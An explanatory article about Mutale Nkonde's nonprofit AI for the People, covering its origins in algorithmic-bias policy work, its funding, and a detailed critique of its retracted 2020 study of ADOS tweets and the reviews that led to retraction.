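# AI for the People: Mutale Nkonde's nonprofit and its work on disinformation aimed at Black Americans

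## Why AI for the People was founded and what it set out to do

AI for the People is a nonprofit communications organisation in Brooklyn, New York. Mutale Nkonde, a former broadcast journalist who became an adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) policy, founded it to bring race into public discussion of technology. The organisation makes films, journalism and online campaigns about the harm that automated systems can do to Black people, and it makes the same arguments to legislators. In 2020 it also studied election messages on Twitter. A Harvard journal published the study in January 2021 and retracted it in December, and Nkonde has been associated with the dispute since.

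### From broadcasting to Congress

Nkonde started at the BBC, where she produced long documentaries about contemporary Black British culture, according to the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study's *Mutale Nkonde*. According to her witness biography (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022), she later joined the external affairs team at Google's New York office and acted as its liaison with Black Girls CODE, a national nonprofit. Through that job she met Yvette Clarke, a Democratic member of Congress from Brooklyn, in 2015. In 2018 she left Google for Data & Society, a New York research institute, to study how algorithms affect Black people. She told Clarke's office that software for sorting CVs, deciding bail and recognising faces was biased against them, and began to help Clarke's staff draft legislation.

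Much of the work was teaching, and at Data & Society Nkonde founded the Dorothy Vaughan Tech Symposium, a series of briefings on Capitol Hill. In *Uprooting Digital Oppression*, a late 2020 interview on the podcast Untying Knots, she counted 25 briefings over about 18 months; the first, titled "What is an algorithm?", filled the room. Three House bills came out of this period, all in 2019: the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, on synthetic media; the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act, on landlords' use of facial recognition; and the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which her biographies mention most often.

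Biographies differ on how large a part she played. Earlier ones, such as Data & Society's *Mutale Nkonde*, describe her as "on the team" that introduced the bills with Clarke's office. A later one, Critical Race Digital Studies' *Mutale Nkonde*, calls her the "lead advocate" for the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The more modest description is safer to rely on, since nearly all of these biographies are the kind that people supply about themselves.

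### The Algorithmic Accountability Act and its afterlife

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced the Senate version of the Act on 10 April 2019, and Clarke led the effort in the House. According to Wyden (2019), the bill would have let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, write rules requiring companies to conduct impact assessments of "highly sensitive algorithms", including those already in use. An impact assessment is a structured check of how a system affects people. Companies would have had to examine their algorithms and training data for effects on accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security. They would also have had to review how well their systems protected personal information and correct any problems the impact assessments found, but the bill would not have banned anything.

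The bill did not pass. ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) lists 31 cosponsors for the House version, all Democrats. Its last recorded movement was a referral to a subcommittee the day after its introduction. A new version, H.R. 6580, was on the agenda of the hearing at which Nkonde testified in March 2022, and senators introduced another in 2023. A separate bill of Clarke's, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), also includes impact assessments.

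According to Nkonde's Oxford Internet Institute biography, *Mutale Nkonde*, the Act's language on "integrating impact assessments into the product design process" went into section 207(c) of H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022. That bill did have a section 207 on civil rights and algorithms. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022), the section would have required developers of algorithms that handle personal data to evaluate the design before deployment, and large data holders to assess potentially harmful algorithms every year, with the evaluations going to the FTC.

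Both bills centered on requiring companies to look for harm in their own algorithms, under FTC oversight. Wyden's bill left the FTC to create that requirement by regulation, whereas section 207 of H.R. 8152 placed the duties on companies directly and split them between developers and large data holders. This supports the claim that the idea carried over, but offers little support for the claim that the "language" did. Influence is plausible because the committee that approved H.R. 8152 had held its hearing on Clarke's newer bill less than five months earlier. But European data protection law already required impact assessments for risky processing, so the resemblance alone cannot establish where section 207's version came from.

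H.R. 8152 came much closer to passing than the 2019 Act. The House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced it by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). The bill did not become law.

### The founding

The sources disagree about when AI for the People began. The MacArthur Foundation, an early funder, dates the launch to 2019 in *AI for the People*. Critical Race Digital Studies gives March 2020. The Oxford biography implies the earliest date, since it describes the organisation as having "launched by leading the advocacy" for an Act that reached Congress in April 2019.

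The March 2020 date is probably that of the organisation's tax-exemption ruling, which the nonprofit directory page *AI for the People Inc*, reproducing tax data, places in that month. Nkonde said that the nonprofit took shape during her 2019–20 fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society. Stanford PACS's *Mutale Nkonde* describes it as still an organisation she "envisioned" at the start of 2020. The project therefore seems to have begun in the second half of 2019 and gained charitable status the following spring. If so, Nkonde carried out the advocacy of early 2019 herself, as a fellow at Data & Society, and later biographies have credited it to an organisation that did not yet exist. The House biography covers the drafting of the bills without mentioning AI for the People.

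Nkonde said money was one of her reasons. Her fellowships had each paid less than $25,000 a year with no health insurance, and she had two children. She concluded that she would need her own legal structure to earn a proper living from the work. She also told Untying Knots that in briefing after briefing, people would not accept that these technologies could make racist decisions.

### Mission and theory of change

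AI for the People set out to counter that disbelief. In its Idealist profile, *AI for the People Inc*, the organisation said it would use television, journalism and film to "change the narrative that tech is neutral", educate policymakers about civil rights, and educate Black communities about how technology affects them. That narrative assumes that a computer cannot discriminate because it has no prejudices. Nkonde argued that people choose the data and the design, and their prejudices can influence those choices.

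Nkonde emphasised popular culture from early on. For a 2020 fellowship project, which Stanford CCSRE's *Mutale Nkonde* lists as "Black Disinformation Resistors", she proposed using hip-hop to teach Black audiences how AI systems control the political information they see. The Berkman Klein Center's *Mutale Nkonde* gives an early version of the organisation's mission, which was to end the under-representation of Black professionals in American technology by 2030. The organisation's funders did not include that goal in the descriptions they published.

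Nkonde first planned to start a policy organization. During 2020, as the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter protests drew attention to surveillance and race, she moved towards communications, reasoning that public stories come before policy and shape it. According to her House biography, she did so because the 2019 bills had not left committee, and she hoped storytelling would build the political will they had lacked. This approach, called narrative change, uses journalism, film and other culture to change the public's assumptions about an issue.

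She cited *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary about climate change, as her model. The precedent is slightly awkward because, by her own account, the film raised public awareness but did not bring action, which her bills had also lacked. She argued that action would come through grassroots pressure, which would change what markets expect, and policy, which would change the conditions in which they operate. Companies would follow both. She had little faith that industry would move towards racial justice unprompted.

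In late 2020 Nkonde described three areas of work, each tied to one of the 2019 bills: algorithms, the integrity of information, and race and biometrics. By 2021, the Nathan Cummings Foundation's *Mutale Nkonde* described only two. "Race, Technology, and the Black Body" dealt with government surveillance, such as facial recognition by police, fingerprinting by immigration authorities and the FBI's use of location data. This interest came partly from a complaint by two tenant activists in Brooklyn, who objected to facial recognition in their building and found that cameras were tracking their organising against it. The other strand, on disinformation, analysed social media to find false political messages and reduce the public's engagement with them. Both strands were meant to lead to Black communities dealing directly with policymakers.

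### Early funding

The MacArthur Foundation gave AI for the People $20,000 in 2020 for a five-month survey of organisations working on race and technology, then $200,000 over two years in 2021 and $350,000 over two years in 2023. The first two grants total $220,000, the figure a critic of the organisation has reported. In May 2021 the Ford Foundation approved $300,000, the organisation's largest grant up to then. The Ford Foundation's *Ai for the People, Inc* gives the purpose as "continuing and deepening leadership" in disinformation research and in countering disinformation for Black communities, which had been one of several strands of the organisation's work.

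Grantable's *Ai for the People Inc*, which compiles tax filings and is therefore a less direct source, lists smaller donors. It shows $50,000 from the Lenfest Institute for Journalism in 2020 and $15,000 from MoveOn.org Civic Action, the advocacy group that partnered with the organisation on its Philadelphia voter campaign that year. Grantable's total for 2020 to 2024 is about $2.4 million from nine funders.

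### Why Black voters were a concern before 2020

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread to deceive. Racialized disinformation targets a racial group or exploits racial identity and grievance. One response is inoculation, which means warning people about a misleading message, or answering it, before they see it. In 2020, the campaign group Win Black did this with More Than a Vote, a voting rights group started by the basketball player LeBron James. In their video, the comedians Desus and Mero gave tips on spotting bad information.

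The main official evidence that Black Americans were targeted comes from the second volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in October 2019. It examined the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans online. The committee found that the IRA had targeted no group of Americans more than African Americans. Over 66 percent of the agency's Facebook advertisements contained a term related to race, and 96 percent of its YouTube content concerned racial issues and police brutality. Its Facebook page "Blacktivist" drew 11.2 million engagements. The IRA ran about 3,400 paid advertisements, a minor part of an effort that included more than 61,500 Facebook posts and 10.4 million tweets. The committee relied largely on the platforms to identify Russian accounts and acknowledged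 that the full scope remained unknown.

Most of this material did not look like election propaganda. In *Manipulation Machines* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2019), Errin Haines described an Instagram account with about 300,000 followers whose operators promoted a Black-owned leather goods company. Posts like that built an audience. The campaigner Shireen Mitchell told Haines that messages discouraging people from voting came later, and that people who had come to trust the accounts believed them.

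Five weeks before the 2020 election, the British broadcaster Channel 4 News reported that it had obtained a database from Donald Trump's 2016 campaign covering almost 200 million voters. In 16 contested states, an algorithm had sorted people into eight audiences. The campaign's chief data scientist later described one of these, labelled "Deterrence", as people the campaign hoped would not vote. In *Trump campaign strategy to deter millions of Black Americans from voting*, Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues counted 3.5 million Black Americans in that category. In Georgia, Black people were 32 percent of the population and 61 percent of the "Deterrence" group; in Wisconsin the figures were 5.4 and 17 percent.

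Those proportions alone do not prove selection by race. Exit polls showed that 89 percent of Black voters chose Hillary Clinton, so any model built to find firm Clinton supporters would have selected a disproportionate number of Black voters. A confidential document that the Channel 4 team saw is stronger evidence. In it, Cambridge Analytica, the campaign's data contractor, stated that the campaign had aimed a video at "AA" (African Americans) and spent $55,000 on it in Georgia. The video showed Clinton calling Black youths "super predators".

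The campaign dismissed the report as "fake news". Brad Parscale, its 2016 digital director, had earlier said he was "nearly 100 percent sure" that the campaign ran no campaigns targeting African Americans. An aide who handled data in 2016 said the "Deterrence" material went unused, according to The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020). CNN (2020) had not seen the data and could not verify the findings. Many of the Facebook advertisements disappeared once the campaign stopped paying for them, so there is no complete public record of who saw which ones.

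The word disinformation also fits some of this material badly. Clinton did say the words in the "super predators" footage, for example. The same problem applies to messages that circulated in 2020. WHYY's *Black and Latino voters flooded with disinformation in election's final days* includes a post in a Facebook group for Black Arizonans saying that Obama "didn't do anything for you", which is closer to an opinion than to a false statement of fact. Dwight Bullard, of the New Florida Majority, a progressive voting rights group, said that the Russian operatives in 2016 had essentially taken up arguments Black people had been having among themselves for decades.

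In 2020 there was little evidence that any of it had kept people from voting. Black turnout in a presidential election fell in 2016 for the first time in 20 years, but it fell from its levels in 2008 and 2012, when Barack Obama was on the ballot, and it was still high compared with earlier elections. One of Channel 4's own journalists called the effect of the alleged deterrence campaign "impossible to measure".

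No direct estimate was available until January 2026, when Kim, Dahlke and colleagues published *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout*. More than 10,000 people had installed an app that captured every advertisement they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election, and the researchers used state voter records to check who voted. Those who saw vote-suppressing advertisements on Facebook were 1.9 percent less likely to vote, according to the alumni magazine On Wisconsin. Non-white users in contested states received four times as many of these advertisements as their white neighbours. This is much better evidence than a national turnout figure, but it compares people whom advertisers had chosen with people they had not, which is presumably why the title includes "likely". The study also does not measure the effect of the IRA's unpaid posts, which made up most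 of the Russian effort.

One case from 2020 avoids these problems of definition. The right-wing activists Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent 85,000 automated calls aimed at Black voters in Pennsylvania, Michigan, Ohio, New York and Illinois. Areeba Shah reported in Salon's *Expert: Misinformation targeting Black voters is rising* that a speaker from a fake civil rights organisation warned listeners that voting by mail could lead the police or debt collectors to them, or help the authorities impose vaccination. The claims were false, and the senders meant to frighten people out of voting by mail. In March 2023 a federal judge, Victor Marrero, ruled that Wohl and Burkman had violated the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act.

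Nkonde thought that Americans like Wohl and Burkman were getting too little attention. She told Untying Knots that the whole world was looking to Russia, and for its first large project AI for the People looked for domestic campaigns instead.

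## The 2020 Twitter study and the Philadelphia voter campaign

Nkonde and her collaborators studied a domestic movement for reparations, American Descendants of Slavery (ADOS). In *Disinformation creep* (2021), Nkonde, Rodriguez, Cortana and colleagues accused ADOS of using breaking news on Twitter to discourage Black voters from voting Democratic. The *HKS Misinformation Review*, a Harvard journal, published the paper on 18 January 2021 and retracted it on 20 December. According to the journal's *Retraction note* (2021), some of the principal conclusions were neither reliable nor valid, so the paper's findings are best read as its authors' claims.

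### ADOS and its position in 2020

Yvette Carnell and Antonio Moore, a lawyer, founded ADOS in 2016. Carnell had worked for two Democratic members of Congress and the Democratic National Committee, according to The Hub, and then started a political call-in show on YouTube. The movement's name describes Black Americans descended from people enslaved in the United States and excludes more recent Black immigrants. By 2020 ADOS had regional chapters and had held a national conference, which the presidential candidate Marianne Williamson and the Harvard professor Cornel West attended.

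ADOS bases its case for reparations on lineage, arguing that the US government owes a debt for slavery and segregation to the descendants of the people it wronged. Its *Black Agenda* puts the present value of the wealth that slaveholders gained at $5 trillion to $10 trillion, depending on the interest rate, and calls for direct payments. The movement wants affirmative action for descendants of slavery instead of for minorities in general, a separate census category for those descendants, and forgiveness of their college debt. It also seeks restored Voting Rights Act protections and strict yearly limits on H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreign workers.

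The lineage argument has scholarly support. A 2020 reparations plan from the Roosevelt Institute names the same group as its beneficiaries and traces the racial wealth gap to the government's failure to give freed people the 40-acre plots it had promised. Nkonde and her co-authors accepted the argument and wrote that this group had a specific legal claim against the US government. One of them, Momin Malik, had written with William Darity, the economist whom ADOS cites in its agenda, a paper on reparations and the spread of the coronavirus.

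The quarrel was about immigration and tactics. ADOS rejected the approach of N'COBRA, a coalition that had campaigned for reparations since 1987 and was willing to work within the Democratic Party. Good Morning America reported that in January 2019 Carnell asked on Twitter which Indian caste Kamala Harris's mother came from, and wrote that she was struggling to find "a foundation for solidarity". Others worried about the accounts using the #ADOS hashtag. The Associated Press's *Black scholars form effort to fight online trolls, disinformation* covers the launch of a project against accounts that discouraged Black people from voting or set them against other communities of color. The project's founder mentioned dubious accounts behind #ADOS.

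For the 2020 election, ADOS promoted "down-ballot voting", asking its supporters to vote for Democrats in the lower contests and leave the presidential contest blank unless the nominee offered a reparations plan. "We haven't encouraged anyone to stay home," Carnell said on the CNN series *United Shades of America* on 16 August, adding that the top of the ticket would get no support without a plan with a budget attached. EURweb's *Harvard School Retracts Paper Attacking ADOS and Its Leadership*, a sympathetic account, gives the same official position. In 2021 the founders described their position more broadly, telling critics that they backed candidates of any party who were attentive to their agenda, according to Moguldom's *Harvard Paper Claims ADOS Not Encouraging Automatic Black Democrat Voting Is Disinformation*.

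The two sides have often talked past each other on the difference between leaving one contest blank and boycotting an election. In Nkonde's *Response to the Misinformation Review* (2021), the research team cited the CNN interview as evidence that Carnell had asked Black Americans not to vote in the presidential election. That fairly describes what she wanted people to do with the presidential line if her condition went unmet, but it poorly describes her advice about voting overall. According to ADOS's account in Abrahams (2021), *Post-publication review*, a different group, Foundational Black Americans, did favour abstaining at every level. The paper called that group "related", but ADOS denies any affiliation.

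### How the team collected and read the tweets

The team first built a keyword sample with a free program called GetOldTweets3. They searched for tweets posted between 1 November 2019 and 30 September 2020 that mentioned "ADOS", "LineageMatters" or "AmericanDOS". In September 2020, Twitter cut off the access that the program relied on, so the team used another tool to reproduce the search. The final sample contained 534,000 tweets, and the team published their ID numbers so that others could download those that still existed.

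A scrape like this is neither complete nor random, so it is a poor measure of how much people were tweeting on a given day. The team measured daily volume with the firehose, the complete stream of public posts. The advocacy group MoveOn arranged access through a commercial analysis company. This second set held 1.36 million tweets, of which 1.1 million used #ADOS, and the team plotted the daily counts against events in the news. They could search the stream by date and keyword and read the results, but could not download the tweets for systematic analysis.

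Even the firehose contains only posts that still exist when someone searches it. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers compared daily counts for February to July 2019 that they had obtained in July 2019 with counts for the same days obtained in October 2020. Using a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, they estimated that 17 percent of #ADOS tweets had disappeared. The estimate comes from months before the study period, so the loss during the study may have been larger or smaller. The researchers did not know whether users had deleted the posts or Twitter had suspended the accounts, and they had no equivalent figure for Twitter as a whole. The 17 percent is therefore a reason to expect gaps in the daily counts, not evidence that the accounts were fake. The team also ran a program that estimates how many accounts are automated, but the paper gives no result from it.

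The authors described using a procedure called computational grounded theory to find themes in the text. They first used a structural topic model, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together, to roughly identify the subjects under discussion. They then used those subjects to guide a close reading, and used machine learning to check whether their themes held across the whole dataset. None of those results appears in the paper. Nkonde and her co-authors later explained that this work was exploratory and had supplied background understanding, "rather than the source of the findings". By their account, the weekly collections used for the topic models ran from 13 August to 11 November 2020, which overlaps with the period the paper covers by only seven weeks.

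The findings came from much less material. Team members looked through the firehose results by hand, identified news stories that had set off bursts of activity, and picked tweets to illustrate them. They acknowledged choosing the candidates "that best illustrated the point we wanted to make". Examples can legitimately illustrate a pattern, but tweets chosen this way cannot show how common it is, even in a study that drew on half a million tweets.

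### Disinformation creep and the four findings

The authors coined the term "disinformation creep" for mixing legitimate grievances with slight distortions of breaking news to support a position against the audience's own interests. They thought it worked best on marginalised groups, because newspapers and parties neglect those groups' real complaints, so someone else can take them up. The paper places ADOS in a history that runs from Soviet interest in the Scottsboro Boys, nine Black teenagers falsely accused of rape in Alabama in 1931, to the Russian campaign of 2016. But the authors did not claim to have found Russian accounts behind ADOS, and focused on its message, which domestic groups could exploit just as easily.

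Their first finding was that disinformation creep pushed followers to the right on immigration. Their example was a tweet from 29 March 2020, early in the pandemic, in which Carnell linked to a news story about the US–Mexico border and used the phrase "borders matter". They read the phrase as a play on "Black Lives Matter" that used anti-racist language to support racist policies. They also noted that Carnell had sat on the board of Progressives for Immigration Reform, a group that favours lower immigration. Her support for border control is plain from the tweet, but the wordplay is harder to establish because "matter" is an ordinary verb.

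The authors then turned to popular culture and the actor Chadwick Boseman, the star of *Black Panther*, who died on 28 August 2020. Five days later Moore promoted an episode of his YouTube show with a link to an essay criticising the film's portrayal of Black Americans. The authors found it telling that he had used the moment to talk about reparations instead of expressing shock. They also wrote that Boseman's death had "barely registered", because there were few #ADOS tweets on the day he died. That count is weak evidence, because Boseman's account announced his death only at 10 p.m. Eastern time, as Desmarais (2021) pointed out in *Post-publication review*.

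For the presidential race, the paper cites Carnell's CNN interview and a tweet of 14 August from an ADOS account in Sacramento, which promoted #ProjectVoteDownBallot and explained how to cast a ballot without choosing a president. The paper calls such messages a "tangible threat to Black voter turnout". It points to Michigan in 2016, where more than 75,000 voters left the presidential contest blank and Donald Trump won by about 10,000 votes. Those figures do not show why people left the contest blank, or that ADOS had anything to do with it. People who vote only in the lower contests still count toward turnout, so any threat was to the Democratic nominee's vote total.

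The last finding was that ADOS concentrated on suppressing the Black vote for the Democratic Party. Tweets in the dataset mentioned Joe Biden's and Kamala Harris's accounts more often than Trump's, and ADOS accounts mentioned Harris more than any other politician. The paper also cited Carnell's tweet of 11 August, the day Biden chose Harris as his running mate. Carnell called them "Jim Crow Joe" and "Top Cop", and complained that neither Harris nor Barack Obama was a descendant of American slavery. The paper concluded that Harris's identity mattered more to ADOS than her record as a prosecutor, although the tweet attacks both. The mention counts fit the movement's own account as well as they fit the paper's, because a group trying to win a concession from Democrats would also talk mostly about Democrats.

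The authors had expected ADOS's political hashtags to appear alongside hashtags about COVID-19, and found no such connection. They took this supposed silence as a sign that the movement's concern for Black Americans was disingenuous. Missing hashtags are not enough to support that inference, since people can discuss a disease without tagging it, and Desmarais's partial replication did not support the charge that the movement was unconcerned.

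### Why the concept is hard to test

Fact-checking does little to show that these examples are disinformation, because Harris is the daughter of immigrants and a voter can leave the presidential line blank and still cast a valid ballot. The researchers also regarded the underlying grievances as legitimate. That leaves their judgement that Carnell's advice was bad for the people who followed it. This depends on a political question, which Carnell could answer wrongly without deceiving anyone. Withholding votes harms Black voters if they gain most by electing Democrats, but it might be their only way to get anything in return if the party takes their votes for granted.

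The study's argument also depended on inferring an intent to deceive, which even some of the movement's opponents did not see. The rapper Talib Kweli, an outspoken critic who supports reparations himself, told Good Morning America that he did not think Carnell and Moore were disingenuous about wanting them. Abrahams suggested that the bursts of activity could have an innocent explanation, since the founders might tweet about ADOS all the time and attract more readers when the news interested Black audiences. Comparing how often they posted on ordinary days and on days with major news would help separate the two explanations. But even if they posted more on days with major news, that would show only that they timed their posts, as most campaigners do.

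Nkonde and her co-authors conceded much of this. They wrote that, without evidence of intention, their thesis was "only an argument" and not proof, and that calling the messages harmful was a value judgement. They still believed that Black readers would have immediately connected "borders matter" with Black Lives Matter, but they had not checked whether readers did.

They replied that people choose coded language because its meaning is deniable, so a researcher who waits for proof of intent will miss the most skilful manipulators. This is a real difficulty in the study of propaganda, and it would justify investigating an ambiguous tweet further, but not assuming what the tweet means. The concept as defined gives a researcher no way to tell a manipulator from a sincere activist whose strategy the researcher thinks is mistaken. The paper also applies it flexibly, using the same term for the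 Trump campaign when it claimed the approval of the rapper Ice Cube, whose "Contract With Black America" drew heavily on ADOS ideas.

### #VoteDownCOVID and the role of MoveOn

The research was meant to inform a campaign. The Lenfest Institute's $50,000 grant for work with Little Giant Creative, a local partner, came in June 2020 from a fund for pandemic information in Philadelphia. The Lenfest Institute (2020) described the project as a Twitter campaign to reduce engagement with COVID-19 disinformation aimed at Black Philadelphians. The team would analyse trending topics and then help Black users identify and refute false claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Media funders gave $750,000 to latest grantees* (2020) describes the same purpose, and neither account mentions voting.

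By the autumn, the work centred on voting. Under the hashtag #VoteDownCOVID, the organisers recruited media makers and activists in Philadelphia with large social media followings, and helped them make and spread messages against voter suppression, online and offline. The aim was to inoculate Black Philadelphians against disinformation through people they already followed. *Disinformation creep* does not name the recruits or describe individual pieces of their work. MoveOn used similar methods elsewhere that year, partnering with influencers such as the Olympic athlete Priscilla Frederick to promote voting.

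MoveOn paid for at least part of the Philadelphia campaign with grant money to Nkonde, Shakira King and Joan Mukogosi. The paper does not give the amount, but it was probably the $15,000 grant from MoveOn's Civic Action arm listed in tax data. The three authors also acknowledged money from the Philadelphia fund, but described it as a general operating grant that had covered salaries while they wrote, a broader use than the project the funder had announced.

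MoveOn had a larger part in the research. It helped collect and manage the study's data and employed five of the ten authors: Ray Serrato, Natalie Martinez, Mary Drummer, Ann Lewis and Malik. Malik did some further unpaid work after leaving. Including the three who received campaign money, eight of the ten had some financial connection to MoveOn, which supported the Democratic presidential campaign in 2020 and ran messages urging Black and other minority voters to turn out. The authors disclosed all of this at the end of the paper and stated that nobody had specifically commissioned or funded the research.

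MoveOn, which was working to elect Biden, supplied staff and data for a study of a movement that was asking Black voters to withhold their votes from him. This interest was disclosed, as journals ask, and does not make the findings false. But it is directly relevant to choosing which tweets to show and deciding whether to call an argument disinformation, the steps that depended most on judgement. Using coders from outside MoveOn who did not know what the team hoped to find would have been a useful safeguard.

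In December 2021 Nkonde wrote that Black-led advocacy organisations across the Philadelphia area had used the research, "effectively defeating ADOS calls to boycott the election". The paper left the campaign's outcomes to "future work", and neither AI for the People nor MoveOn appears to have published an evaluation. A basic one would have compared the share of blank presidential votes in Black neighbourhoods of Philadelphia with the share in similar places that the campaign did not reach. Her claim also assumes that ADOS called for a boycott, but Carnell had said on national television that she was not calling for one. In their response to the journal, Nkonde and her co-authors acknowledged that they had no evidence of whether the Twitter activity they studied had any real effect beyond the platform, so it is unclear whether the campaign had anything to defeat.

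## How the study was reviewed, retracted and taken to court

The ADOS Advocacy Foundation (2021), which Carnell set up that year, published a rebuttal of *Disinformation creep* in June. The foundation demanded a formal apology from Harvard and a retraction in the journal's next issue. According to EURweb's *Harvard Sued for Defamation by Black Activist ADOS Creators*, Moore had been asking for a retraction since February, when he went through the paper on a show with Ice Cube.

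The foundation's main charge was that the authors had decided what ADOS was and then looked for tweets to fit. It quoted their sentence about choosing the examples that best made their point, and accused them of "subjective claims, innuendo, and outright lies". It also called the paper part of a smear campaign by MoveOn, which had employed half the authors.

On voting, the foundation denied that ADOS had ever used breaking news to manipulate Black people into voting Republican or "abstaining entirely" in the presidential election. Leo Carney, a member of ADOS, quotes the denial in an essay for the Mississippi Free Press. It did not cover the paper's further claim that ADOS urged people not to vote for the top of the Democratic ticket, which the movement had done openly, on a condition.

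The journal's editors responded by commissioning two expert reviews of the published paper. Alexei Abrahams, a data scientist at the Harvard Kennedy School with no direct connection to the journal, wrote the first, and Bruce Desmarais, a political scientist at Penn State, wrote the second. Carney's essay wrongly states that Abrahams conducted both reviews at the request of the ADOS founders, and it attributes to him sentences that the editors wrote in the retraction note.

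### What the keyword sample missed

On 5 August 2021, Abrahams used the published ID numbers to download 489,838 of the study's tweets, or 91.5 percent. He went through the foundation's complaints one by one and finished on 7 August.

Abrahams found the foundation's objections generally justified, with exceptions. The foundation objected that the paper called ADOS "largely online" when it was a registered organisation with more than 40 chapters. Abrahams noted that in October 2020, after the study period, Carnell was still describing the registration as a future step. The foundation also pointed to a notice on the ADOS website disowning Foundational Black Americans. Abrahams used the Internet Archive to establish that the notice went up between 26 December 2020 and 10 January 2021, so the authors had probably not seen it before the paper came out on 18 January.

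He also defended the focus on Carnell and Moore, reasoning that a handful of users usually command most of the attention in an online community. That may be true in general, but the two founders together drew only 13.5 percent of the retweets in the data. Moore's account had 7.74 percent and Carnell's 5.77 percent, well ahead of the next account at 2.54 percent. These figures are a good reason to study the two as leaders of the movement, but they give little support for treating their tweets as typical of "the ADOS network", as the paper did.

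Abrahams thought the original keyword search was a defensible way to find out who mattered. But once the team had settled on two people, it was a mistake to keep studying them only through the keyword sample. A timeline sample, which includes everything an account posted, would have suited the question better.

The paper had faulted Moore for not expressing shock at Chadwick Boseman's death, but both founders had tweeted condolences that August, and Abrahams found both tweets. Moore's did not mention ADOS, so the search missed it. The authors left out Carnell's although it carried the hashtag and was in the dataset, so the sampling explains only one of the two omissions.

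It also undermines the authors' interpretation of the low number of #ADOS tweets around the time of the death. They took it as indifference, but Abrahams thought it just as arguable that people had put the campaign hashtag aside for a while to mourn.

When the authors answered the reviews, they changed the accusation slightly to say that the founders had used the death to advance anti-immigrant sentiment "instead of just expressing shock". By adding "just", the authors conceded that the founders had expressed some shock.

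The same problem affected the claim that ADOS showed a "lack of concern" about COVID-19. On 27 February 2020 Moore had posted a YouTube video telling viewers to take the virus seriously. He warned against the false claim that African Americans had genetic protection from it, and went through guidance from NPR, *The Guardian* and other outlets. By August 2021 the video had more than 21,000 views. The authors replied that they had looked at YouTube but not systematically, because that would have taken much longer and they had put speed first. They offered to restate the finding to say that such material existed but was not what drew engagement under the ADOS name on Twitter. They also supplied another counterexample, a blog then called "ADOS Health and Wellness" that had covered the pandemic's effect on Black Americans in the spring of 2020.

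They also cited a 2021 tweet in which the foundation called vaccination a personal choice, and read it as implicit support for vaccine hesitancy. Whether or not that reading is right, the tweet cannot support a claim about how much attention the movement gave the virus in 2020.

### A second sample from 500 accounts

Desmarais, whose review is dated 18 August, measured how much difference the sampling made. He first tried to download the original tweets with the authors' script and got 246,793, about half. He then randomly drew 500 accounts from that set, giving more weight to those that had tweeted more, and collected all their available tweets on any subject up to the end of the study period, 335,092 in total. Finally, he drew a random sample of these, matching the number of tweets for each day in the recovered keyword sample.

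Oddly, he recovered only half of the tweets, while Abrahams had recovered more than nine tenths two weeks earlier. Neither review explains the gap. Users are unlikely to have deleted some 240,000 tweets in that time, so the cause was probably technical. His percentages would barely change if the missing tweets were a random half, but nobody has shown that they were random.

Desmarais searched both sets for a list of terms that almost always refer to COVID-19. They appeared in 4.6 percent of the timeline sample and 3.2 percent of the keyword sample. Both figures are minimums, since people can discuss the pandemic without using a listed term. For comparison, he cited a study of 20 US Senate candidates, which found that about 11 percent of their tweets in October 2020 concerned the virus. He expected a higher share from politicians, especially during the autumn wave. The ADOS figures also include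 the months from November 2019, before the pandemic reached the United States, so the share after March 2020 was presumably larger.

For Boseman, he looked at 29 August because the announcement had come late the previous evening. Obvious keywords for Boseman appeared in about 5 percent of that day's tweets in the timeline sample and about 4 percent in the keyword sample.

The Boseman figures show that the paper was wrong to say his death "barely registered". They come from the same kind of data the authors used, so this error does not depend on the argument about sampling. The authors had counted all #ADOS tweets instead of only those about him.

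The COVID-19 figures are weaker evidence. They are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which described the network as "largely silent" about the effect of the virus on Black communities. But a tweet containing the word "coronavirus" could be a warning, a joke or a denial, and Desmarais did not sort them. He concluded only that this level of attention did not justify the charge that the network was unconcerned.

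The authors replied that they had considered studying networks of users but decided against it because any boundary would be porous. Journalists and politicians follow the most active ADOS accounts without supporting them. They argued that a hashtag at least gives an unambiguous boundary. This is a fair objection to lists of followers, but Desmarais had used 500 accounts that had all tweeted the search terms themselves. Both his sample and the authors' would include critics of ADOS who used the hashtag.

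The team's exploratory weekly collections had included the timelines of leading #ADOS users in selected parts of the country, starting two weeks before Boseman died.

Desmarais's numbers do not bear on the paper's reading of particular tweets, its account of down-ballot voting or its claims about immigration. He declined to judge the interpretations, saying they were largely outside his expertise. He wrote that if he had seen the paper before publication, he would have advised the authors to drop the quantitative analysis and concentrate on discussing selected tweets by the leaders.

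### Steady posting or strategic timing

The paper's central claim was that ADOS timed its activity to exploit breaking news. Abrahams's innocent explanation was that the founders posted steadily and found more readers when there was major news. The paper's own chart fits that explanation, since it shows steady background chatter about ADOS throughout the period. Activity could have jumped on the day Biden chose Harris even if nobody had timed anything.

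The team could have tested this by comparing ordinary days with news days. This would have required little extra data, since the keyword search was built to collect the founders' tweets about ADOS. But it would have required a list of news events drawn up without looking at the spikes, and the team had started from the spikes and looked for the news behind them.

Desmarais complained that the paper did not describe this step and that the published files contained no code for it. The authors answered that there was no code because they had worked by hand. When retweets of one post had clearly caused a spike, they displayed that post. Otherwise, they agreed on one that seemed representative. The paper does not indicate which examples were chosen in which way.

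Abrahams also asked whether the founders were planting ideas or repeating what their audience already believed. The paper's account of manipulation assumes they were planting ideas. Determining which was true would require evidence of followers' views before and after they saw the posts, which nobody had.

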